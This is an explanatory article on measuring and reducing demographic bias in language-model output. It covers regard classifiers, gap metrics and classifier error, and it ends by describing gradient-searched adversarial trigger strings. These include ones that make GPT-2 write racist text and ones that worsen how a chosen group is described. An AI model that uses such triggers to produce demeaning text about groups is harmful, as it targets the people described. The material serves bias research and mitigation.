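# Counter-trigger data augmentation for reducing demographic bias in generated text, and how its effects are measured

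## How language models come to describe groups differently

Counter-trigger data augmentation is a proposed way to reduce demographic bias in the text that language models write. It involves finding the wordings and topics that lead a model to describe social groups unequally, then training the model further on text that pairs the same groups and topics with an equal mix of negative, neutral and positive descriptions. The name is not standard. The idea comes from one sentence in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020), and most of the evidence on it comes from related methods with other names. It differs from the "counterbias" augmentation of *CoBA* (2025), in which a language model breaks a text into short factual statements, alters them, and writes a new text from them.

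The central empirical question is whether a model writes more fairly about people when developers balance the training text in the places where the model is biased, and what it loses as a result.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. If *x* is the opening text and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ are the tokens after it, the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

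P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The opening text is the prompt. To continue it, the model picks a token, appends it, computes new probabilities for the next token and picks again. Researchers call this open-ended generation, to distinguish it from tasks where the model chooses among supplied answers.

A language model can pick the next token by several rules. Greedy search always takes the most likely token, so a given prompt always yields the same text. Most systems instead sample, which means they draw the next token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes two common variants, one that draws only from the *k* most likely tokens and one that draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. Another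 setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Under sampling, one prompt has many possible continuations, some likely and some rare.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of text, with almost the same arithmetic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the sum of −log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens) over the tokens of a desired response. Fine-tuning turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, and counter-trigger data augmentation would also act at this stage.

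### "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as"

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng, Chang and colleagues gave prompts of this kind to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. One continuation of "The man worked as" was "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart", and one for "The woman worked as" was "a prostitute under the name of Hariya".

The prompts differ by a single word in the demographic mention, the part of a prompt that signals a social group, such as "the woman", "the Black man", or a first name that readers associate with a group. The rest is the bias context, a neutral sentence opening that may still lead to biased continuations. Sheng and colleagues wrote ten bias contexts by hand, five about respect ("was known for", "was regarded as") and five about work ("had a part-time job as", "earned money by"). "Worked as" is not disparaging, so any difference between the two continuations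 must come from the mention, random sampling, or both.

Mentioning a person's gender can change which word a language model predicts next. Suppose that in the training text "nurse" follows "the woman worked as a" 30 times in 1,000, but follows "the man worked as a" only 3 times in 1,000. To minimize its training error, the model has to assign "nurse" a probability near 0.03 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. Training cannot distinguish a fact about the labour market from a habit of newspaper reporting or a prejudice of the people who wrote the text, because the model receives all of them as patterns in which word follows which.

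Training text contains many associations between words and gender. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public collection of training text, measured them by taking the difference between how often each word shares a sentence with "he" and how often with "she". *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared counts from training text with a model's output, which was possible because the training text of the model, OLMo, had also been published, as Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the study drew 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that mention the job. Only 28 occupations leaned female, the most female being "homemaker", at 84.8 per cent.

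Thaler and colleagues then tested the reverse of the pair above, naming the job and looking for the gender. They used openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]…" to collect more than three million texts from OLMo and two fine-tuned versions of it. The output of the base model, which had no fine-tuning, closely followed the training counts but exaggerated them. On a scale from 0 (an even split between the sexes) to 0.5 (only one sex appears), the average rose from 0.25 in the Dolma sample to 0.35 in the generated text. Some of that increase may be an artefact of the method. They kept only generated texts with words of a single gender, which tends to push proportions towards the extremes, whereas they counted Dolma sentence by sentence.

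The simple account, in which the model reproduces the associations in its training text, fits pretraining fairly well but fine-tuning less well. One OLMo model was fine-tuned on instruction data in which 61 per cent of the gendered associations were male, yet its output moved much closer to balance. A second version, trained further on preferred and rejected answers, over-represented women in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data, though still tilted towards men, were balanced enough to reduce the model's earlier skew.

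Newer evidence makes that explanation harder to accept. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested a later model, OLMo 3, at each stage of its training. They asked it for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender, and recorded which gender it gave each worker. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first round of fine-tuning and 3.14 times the base model's after the last stage. But in the roughly 2.1 million examples used in the first round, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 per cent and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male, so neither count accounts for a shift that large.

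A base model does not follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story to complete, whereas they asked the fine-tuned versions to write a story. This difference in prompts could account for some of the jump from the base model to the first fine-tuned version. It cannot explain the further rise between the later stages, which shared a prompt, though the uncertainty ranges for those stages overlap a good deal.

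Fine-tuning raised the share of women nearly everywhere but hardly changed how jobs ranked by that share, so the stereotype remained. Across the whole experiment, the odds that a carpenter was female were 0.006 times those for an artist, and the odds for a secretary were about eight times those for an artist. The number of times each group appears in fine-tuning data is evidently a poor guide to what the model will write afterwards, which is a problem for anyone hoping to correct a model by adding carefully chosen text.

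### Bias as a property of many texts

In the research literature, societal bias mostly means a difference between two sets of generated texts. Sheng and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, look for "distributional inequality in a large set of generated texts". A single sentence, such as the one about the woman named Hariya, cannot be biased in this sense, even if readers would naturally call it biased.

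The definition has a compact form, which Yang and colleagues give as one reasonable choice among several. Let *S* be a function that assigns a score to a text. A model is fair between groups A and B, as far as *S* is concerned, if

E[*S*(text from prompts about A)] = E[*S*(text from prompts about B)]

where E is the average over everything the model might write. Much depends on *S*. In the work that follows it is usually regard, roughly whether a text would make most people think better or worse of the group it mentions.

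A single negative output is weak evidence that a model is biased. If a model writes something negative 10 per cent of the time, whichever group the prompt names, and produces one continuation each for women and men, exactly one of the two will be negative in 18 per cent of trials. Each of those pairs will look like a clear case of bias. With 500 continuations per group, the number that Sheng and colleagues used for each type of context in 2019, chance alone can still produce a gap of almost four percentage points within the usual 95 per cent range. With 7,000 per group, the range shrinks to about one point.

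For *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had the small version of GPT-2 complete "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a" 7,000 times each and extracted the job titles. Sixteen jobs made up half of the answers for men, compared with eight for women. More than 90 per cent of the "software engineer" completions came from the prompt about a man, and more than 90 per cent of the "prostitute" completions came from the prompt about a woman. It took thousands of completions to establish that the unpleasant example from 2019 was not a fluke.

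Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-2 produced more negative text about women than about men when the prompts concerned work, but the reverse when they concerned respect. A striking example, such as the pair of sentences above, can therefore mislead about the direction of a bias. In both contexts, continuations about Black people and gay people were more negative than those about White people and straight people.

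The experimenter's choices also affect the result, however many samples are taken. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) varied those choices one at a time on GPT-2. Using sentence openings from Wikipedia and an automatic score for toxic language, they found text about women 1.07 times as toxic as text about men when the model wrote 10 tokens, and 1.43 times as toxic when it wrote 50. With a different set of prompts, the two figures were 1.27 and 1.23, so the increase with length disappeared. Two standard tools for measuring positive and negative tone gave different results for which sex was described more positively. Some sentences counted as toxic were not hostile to their subject, such as one that described a bride as the victim of a rape. Any claim that a method has reduced bias therefore needs evidence from more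 than one set of prompts and more than one setting.

GPT-2 is an old, small model, and the details have changed since. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) covers 22 language models, almost all of which overused "she" for stereotypically female occupations and mostly used "he" for stereotypically male ones. The gap in how favourably the text describes women and men has become less predictable. In the base version of OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found that regard was slightly higher for women than for men, by a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between teachers and mechanics was more than ten times as large. A current model may therefore describe women and men in almost the same tone but still associate them with different occupations.

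Whether a given inequality is wrong is a separate question. Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-2's job associations with American employment statistics and found that they mostly reflected the real skew, and that where they differed from it, they were often closer to parity. Whether a model should mirror the labour market or correct for it is a question about values that the formula above does not resolve.

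### Three places to intervene

The route from training text to finished sentence offers three places to act on a bias.

The earliest point at which developers can intervene is the training data. They can add, remove or rewrite text before pretraining or fine-tuning so that the model learns more even associations. The best-known method of this kind is counterfactual data augmentation, which typically copies training sentences and swaps the group they mention, for example by changing "he" to "she". Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, describe its purpose as balancing demographic attributes in the training data.

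The prompt also affects how a model describes a group. Each token the model generates depends on all the text before it, so a few words added in front of a prompt can change the description. Sheng and colleagues used automatic search to find strings that worsen the treatment of a chosen group, and others that improve it for all the groups concerned.

The last place to intervene is decoding, the step at which the program picks tokens. Methods at this step adjust the model's output probabilities, for instance by making undesirable words less likely, without changing the model or the prompt.

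Adding a string to the prompt or a rule to the decoding step requires no training, but it works only as long as someone keeps it in place. Sheng and colleagues also warn in their 2021 survey that steering a model while it writes can make the text incoherent. Training changes the model itself, so its effect should carry over to prompts nobody anticipated. But training is expensive, and impractical to repeat for each newly discovered bias. Counter-trigger data augmentation uses added strings to find a bias and training data to remove it. When the survey appeared, it was still unclear whether balancing data works as well for open-ended writing as it does for more constrained tasks.

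## Regard and the gap between groups

Most researchers who work on bias triggers score each text for regard, a measure that Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2019. A text has positive regard for a group if it would make most people think better of that group, negative if it would make them think worse, and neutral if it would do neither.

### Regard, sentiment and toxicity

Earlier studies often measured bias by sentiment, which is the overall tone of a text, whereas regard covers only what the text implies about the demographic group. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for the demographic mention, has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

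Regard and sentiment differ most when the text is about work. When people labelled the same sentences for both, the rank correlation between the labels was 0.95 in contexts about respect and 0.70 in contexts about occupation. Descriptions of jobs tend to use neutral language, and readers supply the judgement. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. One of them, VADER, which combines scores from a word list by fixed rules, had a correlation of 0.54 with people's regard labels on occupation sentences. Sheng and colleagues also scored GPT-2's output for both, and the gaps between groups in negative text were wider when measured by regard, so a study that relies on sentiment may understate the bias.

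Toxicity is narrower than regard. *BOLD* (2021), which introduced a large set of sentence openings from Wikipedia for testing language models, counts a text as toxic if its language is disrespectful, abusive, unpleasant or harmful. A sentence can lower readers' opinion of someone without such language, for instance by calling them an escort. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, point out that toxicity, unlike bias, is a property of a single text. They tested a large version of GPT-2 on 175 prompts and on copies with the gendered word swapped. A method aimed only at toxicity cut the rate of toxic output from 71.4 to 28.3 per cent but did not reduce the difference in regard between the sexes, which was small both before (0.81 per cent) and after (1.14 per cent).

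Toxicity tools can give conflicting results, as sentiment tools do. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-3 continue the *BOLD* openings by ten tokens and divided the average score for women by the average for men. The ratio was 1.83 with one toxicity classifier and 0.85 with another, so which sex received the more toxic text depended on the classifier. The ratio for regard was 1.03.

### How people labelled regard and a classifier learned it

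For the 2019 study, Sheng and colleagues combined six demographic mentions with ten bias contexts and took six generated texts for each combination, 360 in all. They cut each text to at most one sentence and replaced the mention with "XYZ" so that annotators would not react to the group itself. Three annotators then judged how the sentence would affect most people's regard for XYZ. They could answer positive, negative, no impact, mixed, opposed (when large groups of readers would disagree) or nonsensical.

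The guidelines tie regard to a person's own characteristics. Being fired lowers regard because it usually follows from something the person did. Being laid off does not lower it, and being murdered by a neighbour has no effect. Working as a doctor raises regard and working as a waitress leaves it unchanged, so a model that describes men as doctors and women as waitresses will show a regard gap. But regard measures favourable treatment, so it misses much of what people mean by a stereotype. A model that always describes men as electricians and women as librarians may show no gap if readers respect the two jobs equally.

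Annotators agreed moderately well. The usual statistic is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In 2019 it was 0.49 over all six labels and 0.67 over the three main ones. Sheng and colleagues kept the 302 sentences whose majority label was positive, negative or neutral, and used 212 of them to fine-tune BERT, a Google language model that developers often adapt to classify text. BERT labelled about 79 per cent of the test sentences correctly, over 20 percentage points more than any alternative they tried. But the test set held only 30 sentences, so the true accuracy could easily be 14 points higher or lower.

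For the 2020 study, Sheng and colleagues used a later version that combines the votes of three BERT models. It scored 92 per cent on development data and 80 per cent on test data. The test score is the better guide to performance on new text, because developers use development data to choose a model's settings, which tends to inflate the development score.

The researchers also compared the classifier's scores with human labels. Three annotators labelled each of 2,400 GPT-2 texts, with an average kappa of 0.40. It rose to 0.53 when the researchers dropped the mixed and nonsensical labels, about a fifth of the total. They then compared each group's average human and automatic scores, with and without triggers in front of the prompt, and found a rank correlation of 0.69. This supports the classifier for large differences, since the triggers were meant to push regard sharply up or down and so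 the averages were unusually far apart. Ranking women and men on plain prompts is harder because the gap may be a few points.

### Turning labels into a gap

Let p⁺, p⁰ and p⁻ be the shares of a group's texts with positive, neutral and negative regard. If each positive text counts as 1, each neutral text as 0 and each negative text as −1, the average regard for group *g* is

R(*g*) = p⁺(*g*) − p⁻(*g*)

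which runs from −1 to 1. The most common ways to compare groups are:

- the gap in average regard, R(A) − R(B)
- the gap in negative share, p⁻(A) − p⁻(B)
- the ratio of positive to negative texts, p⁺(*g*) / p⁻(*g*), worked out for each group and then compared.

With *K* groups there are many possible pairs, and a single figure for the spread is handier. One choice is the variance of the group averages around their mean R̄:

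V = [(R(1) − R̄)² + (R(2) − R̄)² + … + (R(*K*) − R̄)²] / *K*

The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another measure in this family, Full Gen Bias, which also uses a variance.

A gap is not a level. The table gives invented figures for three models.

| Model | Group | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Average regard | Positive ÷ negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
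| 1 | A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.00 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.00 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 5 |
| 3 | B | 5% | 40% | 55% | 0.50 | 11 |

Suppose a developer starts with model 1. Model 2 has no gap, but only because its texts show lower regard for group B (levelling down). Model 3 produces far fewer negative texts about both groups and halves the gap in average regard and in negative share. However, B's ratio of positive to negative texts is 2.2 times A's, up from twice in model 1, so model 3 is slightly more unequal by that measure. Model 2 scores best on every measure of the gap and model 3 on every measure of the level, so a study needs to report both the gap and the level.

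Ratios also become erratic when the denominator is small. Akyürek and colleagues found GPT-2's text about Sikhism to be 18 times as toxic as its text about Hinduism when the model wrote 10 tokens, and 3.8 times as toxic when it wrote 40. Average regard is zero both for a group that gets only neutral text and for one that gets half positive and half negative text, so the shares of positive, neutral and negative text need to be reported with it.

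In practice, the gap between groups and the overall level of regard can change together. In 2020, Sheng and colleagues tested DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 for conversation, with questions about people whose first names were popular among either Black or White Americans. Average regard was 0.30 for Black names and 0.37 for White names. Putting a mitigation trigger before the question raised these averages to 0.53 and 0.52, nearly closing the gap.

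Sheng and colleagues tested whether the original gap of 0.07 could be due to chance by shuffling the names into two random sets 100 times. The resulting gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. The paper reports a z-score of 22.7, which would all but rule out chance. But 0.07 divided by 0.03 is about 2.3, so the published figure looks ten times too large, perhaps because the calculation divided the standard deviation by the square root of the 100 shuffles. At a z-score of 2.3, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The gap is probably real, but the evidence for it is only moderately strong.

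### BiasScore

When a test covers dozens or hundreds of groups, comparing them in pairs is impractical. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, compare each group with a common background instead. The background *B* is the share of negative texts over all prompts, whichever group they mention. A text counts as negative if a classifier finds it toxic or finds its regard negative, depending on the set of prompts. Then

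BiasScore = 100 × (number of subgroups with p⁻(*g*) > *B*) / (number of subgroups)

The ideal is zero, meaning that no subgroup fares worse than the background.

BiasScore counts the groups above the background without measuring how far above it each one is. If four groups of equal size have negative shares of 10, 10, 10 and 30 per cent, the background is 15 per cent and one group is above it, so BiasScore is 25. If the shares are 12, 16, 16 and 16 per cent, the background is still 15 per cent, but three groups are above it, so BiasScore is 75, even though no two groups differ by more than four percentage points. For this reason, Esiobu and colleagues also recommend tracking the highest negative share in any subgroup.

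In practice, the measure compares the background with the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for each subgroup, calculated by resampling the model's responses 10,000 times. A subgroup therefore counts against the model unless there is good evidence that it is not above the background. This rule is cautious, but it also means that using fewer texts per subgroup widens the intervals and raises the score. The score also depends on which groups a test covers. The 175-billion-parameter model OPT scored 50 on the original regard prompts, which cover six groups, but 84.5 on an extended set with more than 700 identity terms. The higher figure is open to doubt because it relies on the classifier's ratings of text about groups for which it had no labelled examples.

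### What classifier errors do to a gap

Since a classifier supplies nearly all the labels, its mistakes pass into every measure above. A simplified case with two labels, negative and not negative, is enough to follow the effect. Let *p* be the true share of negative texts, *s* the share of negative texts that the classifier labels correctly, and *f* the share of other texts that it wrongly labels negative. The observed share is

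*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time on both negative and non-negative texts, so that *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. If 40 per cent of the texts about group A are truly negative, the observed share is 0.32 + 0.12 = 44 per cent. If the true share for group B is 20 per cent, the observed share is 0.16 + 0.16 = 32 per cent. The observed gap is therefore 12 points, although the true gap is 20.

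If the error rates are the same for both groups, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*), here 0.6. The classifier then cannot create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one. Comparisons before and after training also remain fairly reliable, because a method that halves the true gap halves the observed one.

Unequal error rates are far more damaging. In this example, *s* is still 0.8 for both groups, but the false-alarm rate *f* is 10 per cent for group A and 20 per cent for group B, perhaps because the classifier learned to associate B's name with bad news. If the true share is 30 per cent for both, the observed shares are 0.24 + 0.07 = 31 per cent for A and 0.24 + 0.14 = 38 per cent for B. The measured gap is seven points even though the model treats the groups identically. The same errors can also hide a real gap, since true shares of about 31 per cent for A and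 20 per cent for B would both appear as 32 per cent.

If *s* and *f* are known for each group, the formula *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) corrects the distortion. Estimating them takes a lot of hand-labelled text from each group. With 100 texts that are truly not negative, an estimated false-alarm rate of 20 per cent is uncertain by about eight points either way, which is as large as the false gap in the example.

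### Whether the classifier treats groups alike

A swap test can detect this kind of bias. The tester changes only the demographic mention in a set of sentences and runs the classifier on both versions. Kraft (2021), in *Triggering Models*, did this with a German regard classifier modeled on the 2019 one. The sentences were 966 continuations of prompts about "the person", written by a German version of GPT-2. Changing "the person" to "the man" or "the woman" made no significant difference to the labels, but changing it to "the German" or "the Turk" did, with more neutral labels for Turks.

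Kraft had balanced the classifier's training data between women and men but not between nationalities, which probably explains the pattern. Finding no bias between one pair of groups is therefore no evidence about another pair, and Kraft advises repeating the check before any new use.

A classifier can pass a swap test and still mismeasure the gap between groups. Kraft's classifier tended to label sentences about occupations neutral, including "The man had a job as a pimp", the type of sentence for which Sheng and colleagues devised regard. If a model writes about the jobs of one group and the character of another, the classifier will miss more negative text about the first group, even if swapping the names changes nothing, because the errors come from the subject matter.

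The evidence for the English classifier is thinner. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) applied several automatic measures to Reddit comments that mention majority and minority groups. Sentiment and toxicity scores varied with the group, while regard scores stayed fairly stable. According to the survey, this suggests that the regard classifier reacts less to identity words, but it may also mean that the classifier misses harmful nuance. Both explanations fit the result, since a classifier that labelled nearly everything neutral would also produce stable scores.

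Toxicity classifiers have a worse record here. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) found one so sensitive to certain identity terms that even highly positive statements about the group could not offset their effect. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on the language model Gopher, warns of bias in both toxicity and sentiment classifiers. It mentions regard as an alternative to sentiment for measuring bias, but notes that regard classifiers exist only for certain groups. *BOLD* therefore applied regard only to gender and race. *AccessEval* (2025), however, uses regard to measure bias about disability, although the classifier's original training data did not cover disability.

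A regard classifier's reliability depends on the kind of text as well as the group. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, object that the existing classifier was trained only on templated sentences such as "XYZ was regarded as …", which makes it hard to apply to realistic prose. They trained a replacement on web sentences about 97 identity keywords, labelled by the language model Mixtral. On a test set double-checked by two Mixtral models, it reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.91 overall and 0.82 as an unweighted average. These scores measure agreement with Mixtral, not with people, and Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's judgements may be biased.

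### Regard in 2026

Researchers still use the classifier on recent models. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared three small Gemma models from Google, one of which, VaultGemma, had gone through pretraining with a technique that limits the influence of any single training example. They work out the gap between groups for each of the three labels and then average the absolute values:

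mean absolute gap = (|Δ⁺| + |Δ⁰| + |Δ⁻|) / 3

The three shares for each group add up to 100 per cent, so the three gaps between groups add up to zero, and the largest equals the other two combined in size. The mean absolute gap is therefore always two thirds of the largest gap, and does not show which label or group is involved. For Gemma-3-1B on the *BOLD* openings, the mean absolute gap was 5.36 points. Text about women was positive more often than text about men, by 8.05 points, and text about men was negative more often, by 1.64 points.

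Which model appears fairest also depends on the prompts and the measure. VaultGemma had a much smaller gender gap in regard than Gemma-3-1B on *BOLD* (0.75 points against 5.36), but a larger one on HolisticBias, a set of templated prompts (2.35 against 0.90). The third model, Gemma-2-2B, had the smallest gender gap on *BOLD* when measured by sentiment.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, use a different baseline. Some Wikipedia openings lead naturally to grim facts, and a model that completes them accurately will score as negative. To allow for this they subtract the score of the original Wikipedia text:

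relative negative regard = negative regard of the model's text − negative regard of the reference text

Negative regard here is the probability that the classifier gives to the negative label. Values are relative to Wikipedia, so a value near zero means the model's text is about as negative as Wikipedia's, a value above zero means it is more negative, and a value below zero means it is less negative. A value of zero doesn't show that the model is fair, because Wikipedia may itself describe groups unequally.

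Haq and Saldías applied the measure to more than 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, comparing groups of users rather than groups described in the text. Relative negative regard was 0.016 higher in responses to prompts in Singaporean English than in responses to prompts in standard American English. Each user profile received the same openings, so the reference score cancels when two profiles are compared on the same opening. Subtracting it matters more when the openings differ, as when one set comes from articles about women and the other from articles about men. An effect of 0.016 is small for a classifier with known errors. In their methods, Haq and Saldías describe a hand audit of 504 responses for the refusal detector, but none for regard.

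### Human checks and model judges

Researchers usually address doubts about the classifier by having people label part of the output. Akyürek and colleagues recommend this for any study of bias in generated text. Human labeling guards against gross classifier failures, but people have biases of their own, as *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) points out. The paper adds that equal regard scores on a limited set of templates do not prove that a model is free of bias.

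Others replace the classifier with a large language model that answers a question about each text. Such a judge can handle long passages and any group named in the instructions. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) used votes from three models to label which groups a generated debate portrayed as modern and which as stereotyped. Two of its authors audited 500 responses and agreed with 92 per cent of the unanimous labels. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two judge models answered questions about gender roles in 100 stories and matched the majority of four human annotators between 69 and 86 per cent of the time, depending on the question. That range includes the old regard classifier's 80 per cent, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

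Judges can distort the size of a gap too. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that its judge's bias scores correlated with people's, but people used a narrower range, scoring higher where the judge scored low and somewhat lower where it scored high. The difference between two judge scores may therefore overstate the difference readers would perceive, whereas classifier errors that are equal across groups understate it.

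Haq and Saldías avoided model judges because of circularity, the risk that one language model will share another's biases and so fail to penalize them. A related circularity arises when the same score is used both to select texts and to measure the improvement. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested for this with climate messages written for different audiences, using 660 pairs that differed by gender and 1,980 that differed by age. One model rewrote the messages, another chose among the rewrites, and a third rated the result without access to the group labels. Ratings varied with the evaluator's model family and the wording of its prompt. Narrowing the gap on a word-based index of persuasive language made the messages more unequal, on average, in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, according to evaluators from two model families. A developer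 who uses the regard classifier to choose balanced training text would therefore need another measure, or human raters, to establish that the trained model is fairer.

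## Triggers that change how a group is described

The sentences labelled to train the regard classifier can also guide a search for text that changes how a model describes people. In 2020, Sheng and colleagues searched for bias triggers, short strings of tokens that make the model's text about a group more or less favourable when placed before a prompt. A mitigation trigger is a string chosen instead to make text about all the groups concerned less negative.

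The idea began as an attack in 2019, when Eric Wallace and colleagues found strings that made GPT-2 write racist text after harmless openings such as "my mother", regardless of whom the prompt was about. Sheng and colleagues then looked for strings whose effect depended on the group in the prompt. They and later researchers ran their searches on GPT-2 and closely related models, so the figures below are a poor guide to current systems.

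### The material for the search

The search needs prompts, such as "The man was regarded as", and target samples. Each target sample is a possible continuation with a known regard label, such as "a thief" (negative) or "an inspiration for her students" (positive). Sheng and colleagues took the targets from the sentences people had labelled for the 2019 study (117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive). They replaced the placeholder "XYZ" with a mention of the group they were working on, so they could use the same descriptions for every group.

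The trigger search uses many of the same sentences that the regard classifier was trained on. A trigger chosen to make the positive sentences more likely will therefore tend to produce text that the classifier labels positive, whether or not readers would agree. The results need human ratings as well as automatic ones.

### Association and dissociation

For a trigger *t*, a group *d* and a regard label *r*, the search uses the score

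F(*r*, *d*) = Σ log P(*y* | *t*, *x*)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a prompt *x* about group *d* and a target sample *y* with label *r*. P(*y* | *t*, *x*) is the probability that the model continues the trigger and prompt with exactly that target. Raising F associates the group with the label, and lowering it dissociates the two.

To make a model describe group 1 badly and group 2 well, the search maximizes

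α[F(neg, 1) + F(pos, 2)] − β[F(pos, 1) + F(neg, 2)]

The weights α and β set the balance between association and dissociation. Sheng and colleagues tried values of 0, 1 and 2 and found that setting both to 1 worked best. Early tests suggested that the subtracted terms strengthen the intended associations.

For a mitigation trigger, both groups get the same treatment:

α[F(neu, 1) + F(pos, 1) + F(neu, 2) + F(pos, 2)] − β[F(neg, 1) + F(neg, 2)]

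This formula does not compare the groups, so a trigger that helps only the group the model already treats better can score as highly as one that helps the other group. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat reducing negative text for everyone as a way to narrow the gap. This works if negative text falls by the same proportion for both groups. For example, if shares of 40 and 20 per cent both halve, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If both shares fall by ten points instead, the gap stays at 20 points.

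The score can also misrepresent changes in the finished text because it uses a logarithm. Cutting the probability of a negative target from 0.1 to 0.05 improves the score as much as cutting it from 0.0002 to 0.0001, but only the first change would be noticeable in what the model writes. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee better text, so researchers have to generate text with the trigger and measure its regard.

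### Replacing one token at a time

The search starts with a meaningless string of fixed length, such as "the" repeated six times, and improves it one token at a time.

Trying out every token in the vocabulary at every position would take too long, so the program estimates the effect of each replacement. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Let *e* be the embedding of the current token, *e*′ that of a candidate, and *g* the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss (the objective with its sign reversed) changes as each number in *e* changes. The estimated change in the loss is

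(*e*′ − *e*) · *g*

A single gradient calculation ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible replacement, and the program picks one with a large predicted drop in the loss. It works through the trigger string from left to right, repeating until no replacement improves the objective. This took Sheng and colleagues one to two hours on one graphics card.

The finished triggers are mostly gibberish, because the objective does not require them to make sense and GPT-2's tokens are often fragments of words. Sheng and colleagues excluded tokens containing punctuation or digits after noticing that some punctuation led to poorer text. The search ends at a trigger that no single replacement can improve, but a better one may exist. A different starting string or order of examples may lead to a different trigger.

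### Bias-inducing triggers as a diagnostic

A string that makes a model insult a group can be misused, but it can also reveal where the model is weak. For each pair of groups, Sheng and colleagues searched for triggers that amplified GPT-2's existing bias and triggers that reversed it, then compared how far each had moved the text. It was harder to bias GPT-2's text against White people than against Black people, and this difference was larger than the one between straight and gay people. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the model's existing bias is part of the reason. The triggered texts also point to topics on which the model treats the groups unequally, and the researchers suggest adding training text about these topics to reduce the bias further.

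A search for trigger strings gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is, because a better search might find a more damaging string. Failing to find a damaging string is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The gap that a trigger induces between groups shows what a model can be made to write, but hardly anyone would type these strings by accident, so the gap on plain prompts is closer to what users would encounter.

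### Results on GPT-2

Sheng and colleagues tested the triggers on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared men with women, Black people with White people, and gay people with straight people under four conditions: no trigger, a mitigation trigger, a trigger that amplified the original bias, and one that reversed it. They generated 1,000 texts for each group under each condition.

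With the mitigation trigger, the gap in negative text was smaller for all three pairs, and the amount of negative text fell. The bias-inducing triggers also worked in both directions, although the size of the effect varied a lot between pairs. With 1,000 texts per group, chance can shift a gap by about four points either way, so only the large changes are reliable.

The 2,400 texts that people labelled to check the classifier came from this experiment, 100 for each group and condition. After Sheng and colleagues dropped texts without a clear label, between 59 and 100 remained in each set, and the human labels showed a similar pattern. Samples of that size can confirm only large effects, since a negative share of 30 per cent is uncertain by roughly 9 to 12 points. The classifier caught 87 per cent of the texts that people called negative, but only 69 per cent of its negative labels were right.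 It therefore made GPT-2 look more negative than readers found it, with and without triggers, reporting about 126 negative texts for every 100 that people called negative and about 77 positive texts for every 100 that people called positive.

The experiment has two limitations. To reduce noise, Sheng and colleagues scored only continuations of the five contexts about respect and left out the five about work, where GPT-2 had been more negative about women than about men. They also reported only one mitigation trigger for each pair of groups, after trying various settings and looking at the resulting text, so the results don't show how often the search produces a good trigger.

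### From "the Black person" to first names

Sheng and colleagues tested DialoGPT with first names, in questions such as "What was Molly known for?", because few people write "The Black person was known for". They used 40 names popular among Black Americans and 40 popular among White Americans, half of them female and half male. They searched for a mitigation trigger using 16 names from each group, then used the other 24 from each to test whether the effect carried over to new names.

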